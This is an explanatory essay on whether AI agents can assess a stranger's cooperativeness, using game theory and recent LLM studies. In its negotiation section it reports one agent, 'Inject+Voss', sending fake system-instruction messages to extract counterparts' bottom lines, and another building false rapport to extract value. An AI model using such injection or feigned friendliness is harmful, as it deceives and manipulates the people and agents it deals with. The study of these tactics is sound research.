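# Whether AI agents can judge how cooperative a counterpart is before dealing with it, and what that does to cooperation

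## The decision to cooperate with a stranger, and what assessment means

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts on behalf of a person or a company. Agents with different owners may meet on a shared platform to buy services from one another or divide up work, and the platform's operator may have little control over their goals, as the computer scientist Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. Each agent therefore has to decide how far to trust a stranger. How well it can judge the stranger beforehand matters for that decision, and so does whether judging well leads to more cooperation.

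Suppose two agents work for different property firms. Each has cleaned up one half of the same messy land register and could use the other's half. Each must decide whether to send its half before seeing what the other does. No contract covers the exchange, and the two will never deal again. Sending a half costs the sender 1, in computing bills and a lost head start, and is worth 3 to the recipient.

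### The game in numbers

This is a social dilemma because each agent does better by keeping its work, yet both do better if both send than if neither does. The standard two-player model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a later story about two arrested accomplices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs. A player gets the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector.

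The land-register case is an especially simple version, the donation game. As *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* sets it out, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's own payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
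| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

If the other agent sends its half, sending in return leaves an agent with 3 − 1 = 2, and keeping leaves it with 3. If the other agent keeps its half, sending leaves −1 and keeping leaves 0. Keeping is better by 1 in both cases, because an agent that sends always gives up 1. Game theorists say that defection (keeping) strictly dominates cooperation (sending).

For this argument, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about the other's goals or intelligence. But both agents face the same payoff table, so each keeps its work and gets 0, when each could have had 2.

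### What repetition changes

If the two agents may meet again, an agent that defects now may lose the benefits of later cooperation. Let w be the chance that another round follows each round, and suppose the partner sends its work until the first time it gets nothing back, then never sends again. An agent that always sends earns 2 a round, or 2/(1 − w) in total on average. An agent that keeps its work in the first round earns 3 and then nothing. Sending is therefore better when 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3. (The general condition, w > c/b, follows from the payoff matrix for repeated play in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*.) This threshold is low, since at w = 1/3 the relationship lasts only one and a half rounds on average.

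The players must not know which round is the last, though. In a known last round, defection is again the better move because there are no later rounds to protect. Nothing done in the round before can then change what happens in the last, so defection is better there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Language models have not always acted on this reasoning. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told models from 2024 and 2025 that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Four of the five cooperated in every round, while GPT-5 cooperated until the tenth round and then defected in all its games.

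In practice, repeated encounters can greatly increase cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play each other in four social dilemmas, scored so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. The average score was 0.072 in single encounters and 0.587 in repeated ones. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people also cooperated more with a lasting partner, in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models in that comparison showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, so it isn't safe to assume that every model treats a passing stranger differently from a long-term partner.

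Repetition also makes it less urgent to judge a partner in advance. An agent that trusts the wrong partner in round one loses 1, learns from it and stops cooperating. In a single encounter, the agent has no later round in which to use what it learned, so assessing the stranger before acting matters most when there is no repetition.

### What there is to assess

Cooperativeness is an agent's disposition to cooperate across a range of dilemmas. One cooperative act is weak evidence of it, since the agent might have cooperated out of goodwill, on its owner's instructions, or because it expected to meet the partner again.

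In people, one cooperative choice can be a weak predictor of another. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, drew on games played by more than 7,000 people in four countries. In their Norwegian data, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma had a correlation of 0.13 with contributions to a common pool, so one choice accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation between cooperation and giving money to a stranger was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Still, people who had given nothing in either of two games cooperated at a rate of about 30% some four months later, compared with roughly 50% for people who had given part of their money. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* put the same people through ten different situations and also found that they behaved fairly consistently. People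 therefore seem to have a stable disposition to cooperate, but detecting it takes more than one observation.

Competence is another matter again, because an agent may fail to help simply because it is bad at the task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found a neat way to separate the two. They gave ten copies of one model different pieces of information and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Sharing cost nothing, so this was no prisoner's dilemma, and withholding gained nothing either. Left to themselves, groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9% of the best possible output and groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.5%. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time:

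| | Software asks, model only has to share | Software shares, model only has to ask and submit |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 86.4% | 25.6% |

Both groups did badly, o3 mostly because it did not share and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly because it could not organise the work. Someone who saw only the joint results could not have told these causes apart. Both models are from 2025 and their successors may well score differently, but an assessor would still face this problem.

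Politeness is another possible signal, and language models produce a lot of it. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of identical models the outcome of an imagined prisoner's dilemma round, let each one apologise or not, showed each the other's decision and message, and asked for a next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other side had exploited it, then went on defecting even when its opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated. Human politeness may carry more information. *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* reviews studies that link it to fair division of money. But those studies use questionnaires to measure politeness as a personality trait, and a courteous sentence is much weaker evidence of how someone will behave.

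### What assessment can draw on

Assessment here means any judgement an agent makes about how cooperative a counterpart is before it plays the dilemma. The agent can base this judgement on a short interaction, talk, similarity or records.

A short interaction might be a few trial rounds or a probe, which is a question, task or small game that an agent gives the counterpart to see how it behaves. Models already draw inferences from very few observations. For example, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI model's written reason for cooperating, which was that its opponent had cooperated three times and defected once.

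Talk is easier to get and easier to fake, but it can still accompany high rates of cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who chatted with an AI before every round of a repeated game cooperated 85% of the time. The rate was less than one percentage point lower among people who chatted only before the first round.

Similarity works differently because the agent uses itself as evidence about the stranger. If the two run on the same model or have tended to make the same choices, what the agent would do is some evidence of what the stranger will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this by giving models just a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Many cooperated more at some scores than with no score, though the GPT model defected at every score.

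Records such as ratings, transaction histories and reports from earlier partners describe conduct that an agent did not see itself. This information is a reputation when it reaches agents who have never dealt with the counterpart. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models cooperated more with counterparts who had a good reputation, but they were playing repeated games, where there are also other motives to cooperate.

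### Why a good prediction is not enough

Suppose that assessment works perfectly, and one of the two property agents knows that the other will send its half of the register. The left-hand column of the payoff table then applies, and the agent gets 3 if it keeps its own half and 2 if it sends it. The agent therefore has a good reason to meet the stranger, but no reason to cooperate with it.

Partial knowledge of the stranger does not help either. If the stranger cooperates with probability p, sending is worth 3p − 1 on average and keeping is worth 3p. Keeping is worth 1 more whatever p is, so a better estimate of p cannot make sending the better choice.

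Seeing the other player's move before choosing is as good as a perfect prediction, yet it does not help selfish players cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour expects this and does not help him, so both lose their harvest.

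People mostly behave as the argument predicts. In an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, described in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026), players of one-shot games defected on 97% of trials when told that their opponent had defected and on 84% when told that the opponent had cooperated, a difference of thirteen percentage points.

Assessing a counterpart can change an agent's best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the counterpart does. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together for a payoff of 4 each, or either can catch a hare alone for 3, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the partner joins the stag hunt, joining has an expected payoff of 4p, so it is the better choice when p is above 3/4.

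Some philosophers reject the calculation's assumption that p is the same whether or not the agent cooperates. They argue that if the stranger is a near-copy of the agent, the agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the stranger will cooperate too, which changes the result. Others reply that the decision still does not cause the stranger to do anything. The dispute is decades old, and both sides still have committed defenders.

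### Three routes from prediction to cooperation

If p is fixed, prediction can raise cooperation only if there is a change in who plays, what the players care about, or what happens to them afterwards.

Agents can choose whom to deal with. When they can stay out for a payoff of 0, their estimate of p, the stranger's chance of cooperating, matters a great deal. An agent that means to cooperate should go ahead only if 3p − 1 is above 0, which means p must be above one in three. If cooperators can find each other and turn defectors away, cooperation goes mostly to cooperators, which theorists call assortment. But defectors want to meet cooperators even more, since they would take 3 from the encounter. When Orbell and Dawes tested the optional game on people in 1993, players earned more on average when they could stay out. Those who intended to cooperate gained, while those who intended to defect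 generally lost. The statistical analysis suggested that cooperators went ahead more often because they expected others to resemble themselves, and they do not seem to have been judging their partners' character.

Some agents are conditional cooperators, which cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate. Such an agent cares about more than the payoffs in the table. Suppose it dislikes exploiting a cooperator enough to value that outcome at 1.5 instead of 3. Defecting is then worth 1.5p, cooperating is still worth 3p − 1, and cooperating is better once p is above 2/3. The game becomes something like a stag hunt for this agent, and a favourable assessment of its counterpart can lead it to cooperate. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) goes further and argues that cooperation in a single game depends less on players' altruism than on what they believe about each other's altruism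 and how well that belief survives doubt. Assessment can only help in this way if agents have such preferences, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models almost always defect in the plain one-shot game.

Finally, agents may behave better because others are judging them. Suppose the agent that keeps its half of the register tonight will meet a new partner tomorrow, and that partner will hear about it. Keeping its half gains the agent 1 tonight, while a partner who cooperates tomorrow brings it 3. Defecting therefore leaves the agent worse off if the bad report lowers the chance of that cooperation by more than about 33 percentage points, say from 90% to 50%. This gives even a purely selfish agent a reason to behave well, but only when others will hear what it did. The more agents behave well for that reason, the weaker their good conduct is as evidence of what they would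 do unobserved.

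## How accurate an assessment must be for cooperation to pay

An agent that can choose its partners has to judge them correctly often enough to benefit from cooperating. It misses an exchange worth 2 each time it turns away a cooperator, and loses 1 each time it helps a defector. No assessment will be perfect, but according to a well-known argument from philosophy and economics, a cooperative disposition can still leave an agent better off as long as others can usually recognise it.

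### Why a visible disposition might pay

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked how it could be rational to hold back from pursuing one's own interest in a social dilemma. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always takes the most profitable action at the time, and so defects in any one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser is a conditional cooperator who cooperates with people of the same disposition and defects against the rest. Both would return favours for most of a long repeated game. In a known last round, only the constrained maximiser still cooperates, and only if they expect their partner to be one too.

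MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument that acquiring this disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility a person can get from dealing with similar people, and that acting on it is then rational too. The gain comes from how others respond. A conditional cooperator would send its half of the land register to another conditional cooperator but not to a known defector, so the cooperative agent gets 2 and the defector gets 0.

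The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, reached a similar conclusion by considering emotions. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is an advantage wherever people need to trust each other. Frank's 1988 book extended the idea to other feelings. Guilt, for example, stops a person from cheating even when a cool calculation favours it, according to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012).

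*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) says the most sceptically received part of Gauthier's programme is the claim that a rational agent would adopt a disposition that limits its later choices, and adds that he named no mechanism for this. Once the stranger's half of the register has arrived, keeping one's own half still leaves the agent better off by 1, so it has a reason to drop the disposition then. Frank's answer, guilt, works for people to the extent that they can't switch it off at will. An AI agent's developer or owner might bind it through training or fixed instructions before it meets anyone, if training can produce a disposition that lasts.

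An agent benefits from a cooperative disposition only if others can recognize it more accurately than by guessing. Gauthier called people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but without certainty. The main objection is that this may hold for people who can see each other's faces and have known each other a long time, but not for strangers who exchange text. AI agents also lack involuntary physical signs, such as blushing, that could reveal their dispositions.

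The sign of a cooperative disposition must also be harder for a defector to produce than for a cooperator, or defectors will show it too. Biologists call this the green-beard problem. If an individual can have a visible marker without being helpful, those that do so fare best, and the marker soon stops indicating helpfulness. In Frank's theory, this is less of a problem for people because the same emotion causes both the blush and the honest conduct, so a person cannot easily drop one and keep the other. Nothing obvious ties a language model's words to its actions in this way, as Mistral Large 3's empty apologies showed.

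Help is worth as much to a defector as to a cooperator, so a defector will give up just as much to show a sign that attracts help. A demanding sign therefore separates defectors from cooperators only if defectors must give up more to show it or gain less from it. They may gain less if the relationship would have lasted, because an agent that plans to cheat and leave will miss the later benefits.

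In three experiments with more than 2,200 participants, the research team LEVYNA found that costly signals of commitment to a group separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly under time pressure. This may be because selfish people need time to work out that faking commitment would benefit them. If so, the result gives little reason to expect such signals to work among AI agents, which can do that calculation very quickly.

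Gauthier's and Frank's arguments also work only if enough other people help selectively, favoring those they judge to be cooperative. People who help everybody or nobody treat a cooperative person no better than anyone else. This makes it hard to see how cooperation could get started, since a lone conditional cooperator among defectors gets no help from anyone and still sometimes helps a defector by mistake.

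### Assortment

How much discrimination is enough? Start with a population in which cooperators help everyone they meet. Assortment, written r, is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets one. Cooperators pay c every time, but their chance of receiving b is higher than a defector's by r. They therefore earn more on average when

r × b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r must be above 1/3. Suppose cooperators meet each other 70% of the time and defectors meet cooperators 30% of the time. Then r is the difference, 0.4, and cooperators earn 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1, while defectors earn 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If cooperators met each other only 60% of the time, r would be 0.3 and they would earn 0.8, less than the defectors.

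Biologists know this inequality as Hamilton's rule, in which r is the genetic relatedness of the giver and the receiver. Animals that live among relatives get assortment without judging anyone, but strangers on a platform have to assess each other or choose their partners. If defectors are better than cooperators at finding cooperators, r is negative, and cooperators do worse than defectors however large the benefit is.

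### A model with mistaken judgements

A simple model shows how the accuracy of assessment affects whether cooperating is worthwhile. It is only an illustration and uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A share x of the agents are conditional cooperators, and the rest are defectors. They meet once, in random pairs. Each conditional cooperator assesses its partner and helps if it judges the partner cooperative, while defectors never help.

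Two numbers describe the assessment's accuracy. The hit rate, a, is the probability that a conditional cooperator recognises another cooperator as one. The false-acceptance rate, e, is the probability that it mistakes a defector for a cooperator.

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x. Each then helps the other with probability a, so each gets a × (b − c) on average. With probability 1 − x the cooperator meets a defector, and it loses c if it misjudges the defector, which happens with probability e. A defector gets b only when it meets a cooperator that misjudges it. The average payoffs are:

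- Cooperator: x·a·(b − c) − (1 − x)·e·c
- Defector: x·e·b

When nearly everyone is a cooperator (x is close to 1), cooperators earn more than the few defectors if a(b − c) > e·b, or equivalently 1 − e/a > c/b. For this to hold in the land-register game, the hit rate must be more than one and a half times the false-acceptance rate.

When cooperators are less common, they do better than defectors only if

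x > e·c / ((b − c)(a − e)).

Take a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.2. Cooperators then need to make up more than 0.2/(2 × 0.6) = 1/6 of the population. The payoffs on either side of that threshold are:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **0.1** | −0.02 | 0.06 |

If agents copy whatever earns most, cooperation spreads from the first starting point and dies out from the second. The worry about how cooperation gets started is therefore justified, but the threshold isn't very high. A company that put thousands of cooperative agents on a platform at once might reach it, but the owner of a single agent could not.

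The threshold rises steeply as assessment becomes less accurate. The next figures assume that assessors recognise cooperators and defectors equally well, so 80% accuracy means a = 0.8 and e = 0.2.

| Accuracy | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| **60%** | no share is enough |
| **65%** | 58% |
| **70%** | 38% |
| **80%** | 17% |
| **90%** | 6% |
| **95%** | 3% |

So Gauthier's condition that people can do better than guesswork is too weak for this game. An assessor who is right 60% of the time meets it, yet cooperators with that accuracy never overtake defectors. The required accuracy depends on the ratio of benefit to cost. If the benefit were five times the cost instead of three, accuracy above about 56% would be enough in a population made up almost entirely of cooperators.

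Being pickier does not necessarily help either. If the agents accept half as many cooperators and half as many defectors as before, so that a = 0.4 and e = 0.1, the threshold is still 1/6 because it depends only on the ratio of a to e. But everyone earns half as much, because the agents turn down so many good exchanges.

### What a favourable judgement is worth

An agent's judgment that a stranger is cooperative is less trustworthy when cooperators are rare, even if its error rates stay the same. If 50 of 100 strangers are cooperators, an agent with the same rates of 0.8 and 0.2 accepts 40 of the cooperators and 10 of the 50 defectors, so 80% of the strangers it accepts are cooperators. If only 10 of the 100 are cooperators, it accepts 8 of them and 18 of the 90 defectors, so only 8 of the 26 strangers it accepts, or 31%, are cooperators.

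This is an application of Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how strong the evidence for it is:

P(cooperator, given a favourable judgement) = x·a / (x·a + (1 − x)·e)

Helping a stranger gains an agent 3p − 1 on average, where p is the stranger's chance of cooperating, so helping is worthwhile only if p is above one in three. When cooperators are rare, a stranger judged favourably has only a 31% chance of cooperating, so cooperators lose slightly on average by helping. Multiplying the average gain from helping by how often the agent helps gives exactly the payoffs in the model: 0.5 × (3 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.7 in the mixed population, and 0.26 × (3 × 8/26 − 1) = −0.02 where cooperators are rare.

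Cooperators earn more than zero only when they make up more than 1/9 of the population. Between 1/9 and 1/6, they gain from their dealings, but defectors gain more. Cooperators could therefore be satisfied with their results while falling behind defectors.

An assessor's favourable judgements will be right less often on a platform than in a test if defectors are more common on the platform. Suppose four out of five are right in a test with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. On a platform where nine agents in ten defect, fewer than one in three of the same assessor's favourable judgements will be right.

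A second assessor can help a lot if its judgment is independent of the first. If an agent helps only when both assessors approve, the hit rate falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but the false-acceptance rate falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Where one stranger in ten cooperates, requiring both approvals raises the chance that an approved stranger is a cooperator from 31% to 64%. It also lowers the share of cooperators needed to make cooperation worthwhile from 1/6 to 1/30. Much of this gain disappears if the assessors make the same mistakes, as two copies of one language model might.

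Assessing a counterpart may itself reduce an agent's payoff, which the figures so far don't include. When cooperators make up a fifth of the population, they earn only 0.04 more per encounter than defectors, so an assessment that took 0.05 from their payoff would wipe out their advantage. When almost everyone cooperates, an agent that helps everybody gives up 1 per encounter, while one that assesses gives up 0.8 in help, because it mistakenly turns away a fifth of the cooperators it meets. If assessing takes more than 0.2 from its payoff, an agent does better by helping everyone without assessing, but if all agents do that, nothing stops defectors from spreading.

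The model also holds the false-acceptance rate fixed, whereas defectors that learn to imitate cooperators would push it up.

### When agents can choose their partners

Agents in the model deal with whichever partner they meet at random. If they could choose partners, cooperators could pair with each other far more often, unless defectors were just as good at finding cooperators.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested this with 32 artificial agents. The agents were small neural networks, much simpler than language models, that learned to play the prisoner's dilemma by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour according to their payoffs. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. Each agent could see what its opponent had done in its previous game and learned how to respond.

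Son and colleagues first drew each agent's opponents at random from its neighbours in a network. Cooperation did badly when agents had many neighbours. In randomly wired networks where any two agents had more than a 20% chance of a link, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Their explanation is that an agent with many neighbours seldom faces the same kind of opponent twice in a row, so it has little chance to learn that it is worth cooperating with a partner who cooperates in return.

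The researchers then let every agent choose a partner from the other 31, using a separate network that learned which partners brought the highest rewards. Depending on the setting, agents saw each candidate's last one, five or ten actions. In half of the settings they also saw a number that identified the candidate. The researchers ran each of the six settings 20 times, for 200,000 rounds per run, and measured how many of the last interactions were ones in which both agents cooperated.

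Without identity numbers, partner choice led to widespread mutual cooperation whether agents saw one, five or ten past actions, and the final levels did not differ significantly. Partner choice failed when agents saw identity numbers but only one past action. Mutual cooperation rose to about 40% early on, then fell to an average below 30% by the end. With identity numbers and five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation recovered to above 50%.

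To explain why knowing whom you are dealing with would make things worse, Son and colleagues point to how much each side had to learn. Few agents chose a defector as a partner, so a defector mostly played the one victim it had picked and only had to learn to exploit that agent. Many agents chose cooperators, so each cooperator had to learn to retaliate against several different exploiters. With longer records, agents relied more on what others had done and less on who they were, which made it easier to apply one lesson to many opponents.

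Longer records also helped defectors. A defector that saw only an agent's last action, and saw that it was cooperative, could not tell whether the agent helped everyone or retaliated when exploited. Defectors that guessed wrong suffered retaliation and learned to cooperate. With five or ten past actions, defectors could tell the difference, because agents that retaliate have some defections on their record. They could then target the most forgiving agents. Without identity numbers, cooperation still prevailed eventually, but it peaked after about 100,000 rounds, whereas it had spread within the first 50,000 when agents saw a single action.

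These results complicate the argument for visible dispositions. In the simple model, only cooperators assess others, so better assessment always helps them. In this experiment, defectors used the same information to find victims. Cooperators also lacked their most direct protection, the option to leave, because agents could not refuse a game once another agent had chosen them.

### Walking away from a ruthless agent

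Evidence about leaving comes from a negotiation competition held in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), since published in the journal PNAS, recruited 278 people to write instructions for AI negotiators. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition produced 180,098 transcripts.

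The instructions stated that agents could walk away. In the chair sale, an agent that left without a deal gained nothing beyond what it could get elsewhere. In the rental and job talks, it received 500 points out of a possible 3,500. The researchers had another language model rate each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy towards the other side, and compared the ratings with the results.

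Warm agents reached deals significantly more often, and in the rental and job talks they also earned more points overall. In completed deals, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more value. The advantage of warmth therefore came from reaching more deals. For example, a hypothetical agent that takes 80% of the gains but closes four deals in ten averages 32% of what is available, while one that takes half and closes nine in ten averages 45%.

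Another entrant, "The Art of the Deal", was instead instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. According to the press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value even for itself. The release gives no figure for how often this happened. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents in general sometimes got strong terms, but their talks broke down more often. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may put up with bad treatment rather than walk away.

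This is weaker evidence about assessment than it may seem. In these price negotiations, the agreed terms applied to both sides, so neither could accept a deal and then withhold its part, as it could in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents also walked away after experiencing the other side's tactics, so they weren't judging its character in advance.

Counterparts may have noticed mostly an agent's manner. Another entrant, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It reached deals, claimed value for itself and left its counterparts with a good impression. An agent called "Inject+Voss" was more underhand. It sent messages that looked like system instructions, asking its counterparts to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and promising that it would not see the answers. Its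 counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, but their poor opinion did not stop it from being among the best at claiming value.

GPT-4o-mini is also well behind newer models. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in negotiations taken from an MBA course. A stronger negotiator might notice sooner that a friendly counterpart is after its private information, but it might also be better at feigning friendliness to get such information. A competition run entirely on one small model doesn't show which effect would matter more.

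## Whether AI agents have a stable cooperativeness to detect

In the calculations so far, each agent was either a cooperator or a defector in every setting. In practice, an assessor judges an agent in one setting and deals with it in another, so the judgement is useful only if something about the agent carries over. That could be the agent's average cooperation rate, its rule for responding to others, or what it does when nobody can punish it for defecting.

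### Rates, rules and last rounds

An agent's average cooperation rate depends heavily on whom it meets. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. At those rates, its average would be about 93% with a partner that always cooperates and about 5% with one that always defects.

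Those two percentages describe the model's response rule. The rule is more useful to look for than the average, because it can stay fixed while the average changes by almost 90 points.

Even the rule may not cover the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Suppose the two property agents agree to swap their halves of the land register in ten instalments. One kind of agent sends all ten, and another sends nine and keeps the last. They cooperate 100% and 90% of the time, and a partner that always sends gets 20 from the first and 17 from the second. But a single encounter is also a last round. If each agent treats it as one, the first sends its half of the register and the second doesn't.

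### Evidence for lasting response rules

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros looked for habits that persist as conditions change. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most of them, models from OpenAI and Google played against classic programs such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Between tournaments they varied the chance that a game would end after each round. They then calculated how often each model cooperated after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting its opponent and after mutual defection. They called these rates the model's "strategic fingerprint".

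Models from different developers differed in how often they went back to cooperating after being exploited. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so 15.5% of the time when games had a 10% chance of ending each round, and 18.5% of the time when the chance was 25%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 3.4% and 1.7% of the time under the same conditions. In the last tournament, which added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 62.6% for Claude, 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. The percentages varied widely, but GPT-4o mini always went back to cooperating more often than Gemini.

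Gemini's average cooperation rate was far less stable, at 92.5% in the last tournament and 2.2% when games had a 75% chance of ending after each round. The low rate was a sensible adjustment, because with these payoffs, cooperating with an unforgiving partner earns more than defecting only if the chance of another round is above one half. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time under the same conditions. High-scoring agents gained copies between phases, and GPT-4o mini had none left by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

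Pal and colleagues measured response rules more directly. They described a situation to each of five models, such as having just exploited the other player, and asked for the next move 50 times. The models agreed almost completely on what to do after mutual cooperation. They differed most after exploiting the other player: Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated all 50 times, Llama 3.3 70B 49 times, GPT-5 27 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro once and GPT-4o never.

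Claude Sonnet 4 also kept its rule of defecting after being exploited and otherwise cooperating, whether the chance of the game ending after each round was 1% or 50%. That makes it easy to predict, though the chance of the game ending should have mattered to its choices. GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after a defection when games were likely to be short. An assessor would have to learn how a model like GPT-5 adjusts to different games, as well as how it behaves in any one of them.

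### Who stops cooperating at the end

Affonso told models that each game would last ten rounds, which made it possible to see who defected once retaliation was impossible. These three models show the main patterns:

| | Cooperation after opponent cooperated | Cooperation after opponent defected | Cooperation in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
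| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro have fairly similar response rules. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, then stopped completely. Someone who watched those nine rounds would have had little warning. People in such games typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

Affonso suggests that Claude keeps cooperating because training may have led it to value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that its written reasoning mentions fairness even in round ten. The experiment can't rule out that the model instead fails to apply the logic of the last round to its choice. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) provides some evidence of this in weaker models. It found that none of the small models it tested worked backwards from a known ending, and that they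 did not defect in the last round.

An agent may cooperate only because it has overlooked an opportunity to gain by defecting. That cooperation may disappear in a more capable successor, or as soon as an owner's prompt points out the opportunity. An assessor who sees only the agent's choices cannot distinguish it from deliberate cooperation.

Endgame results also depend on whether the players know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models were still cooperating about 90% of the time in round 15 of 15, but nobody had told them it was the last round. The paper's first version counted this cooperation as a failure to foresee the ending, and the second version corrected the mistake.

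In Affonso's comparison, the frontier models played only against fixed programs, with one trial per pairing, while the cheaper models also played each other. Different opponents could therefore explain part of the gap in average cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%) and GPT-5 Nano (1.5%). This is less of a concern for the two models' response rules.

### New versions and new wording

A developer's name does not predict a model's cooperativeness for long. In the 2025 tournaments, OpenAI's models played trustingly and Google's ruthlessly. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An assessor relying on the 2025 results would have wrongly expected GPT-5 Mini to be more cooperative than Gemini 3 Flash. Size matters too,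 since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently across studies. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation in the experiments by Pal and colleagues, and it contributed 93.5% of its tokens to a common pool in the game described in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Yet Affonso found that it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent had defected. Affonso pooled several games and used a setting that makes models' answers more random, while Pal and colleagues used settings that make them nearly fixed. It is hard to see how these differences alone could make a reliable cooperator cooperate more with defectors.

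Wording also has large effects. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reconstructed figures from earlier work in which GPT-3.5, an old model, cooperated 8.7% of the time when a prisoner's dilemma was presented as a business matter and 32.3% when it was presented as sharing between friends. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describing the other player as different rather than similar reduced cooperation. The language of the prompt also matters, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) concludes that cooperation rates are not fixed traits of a model.

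*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found no credible effect. The wording changes that do affect models' behavior mostly suggest a different relationship with the other player or a different aim.

The aim an agent is given has an especially strong effect on how it behaves. Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to an otherwise neutral prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always, while "Think about fair outcomes" made all five forgiving. These are reasonable responses to instructions, and an owner would probably want them, but they mean that an unfamiliar agent's cooperativeness depends on a sentence that whoever is judging it may never see.

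### The model and the agent built on it

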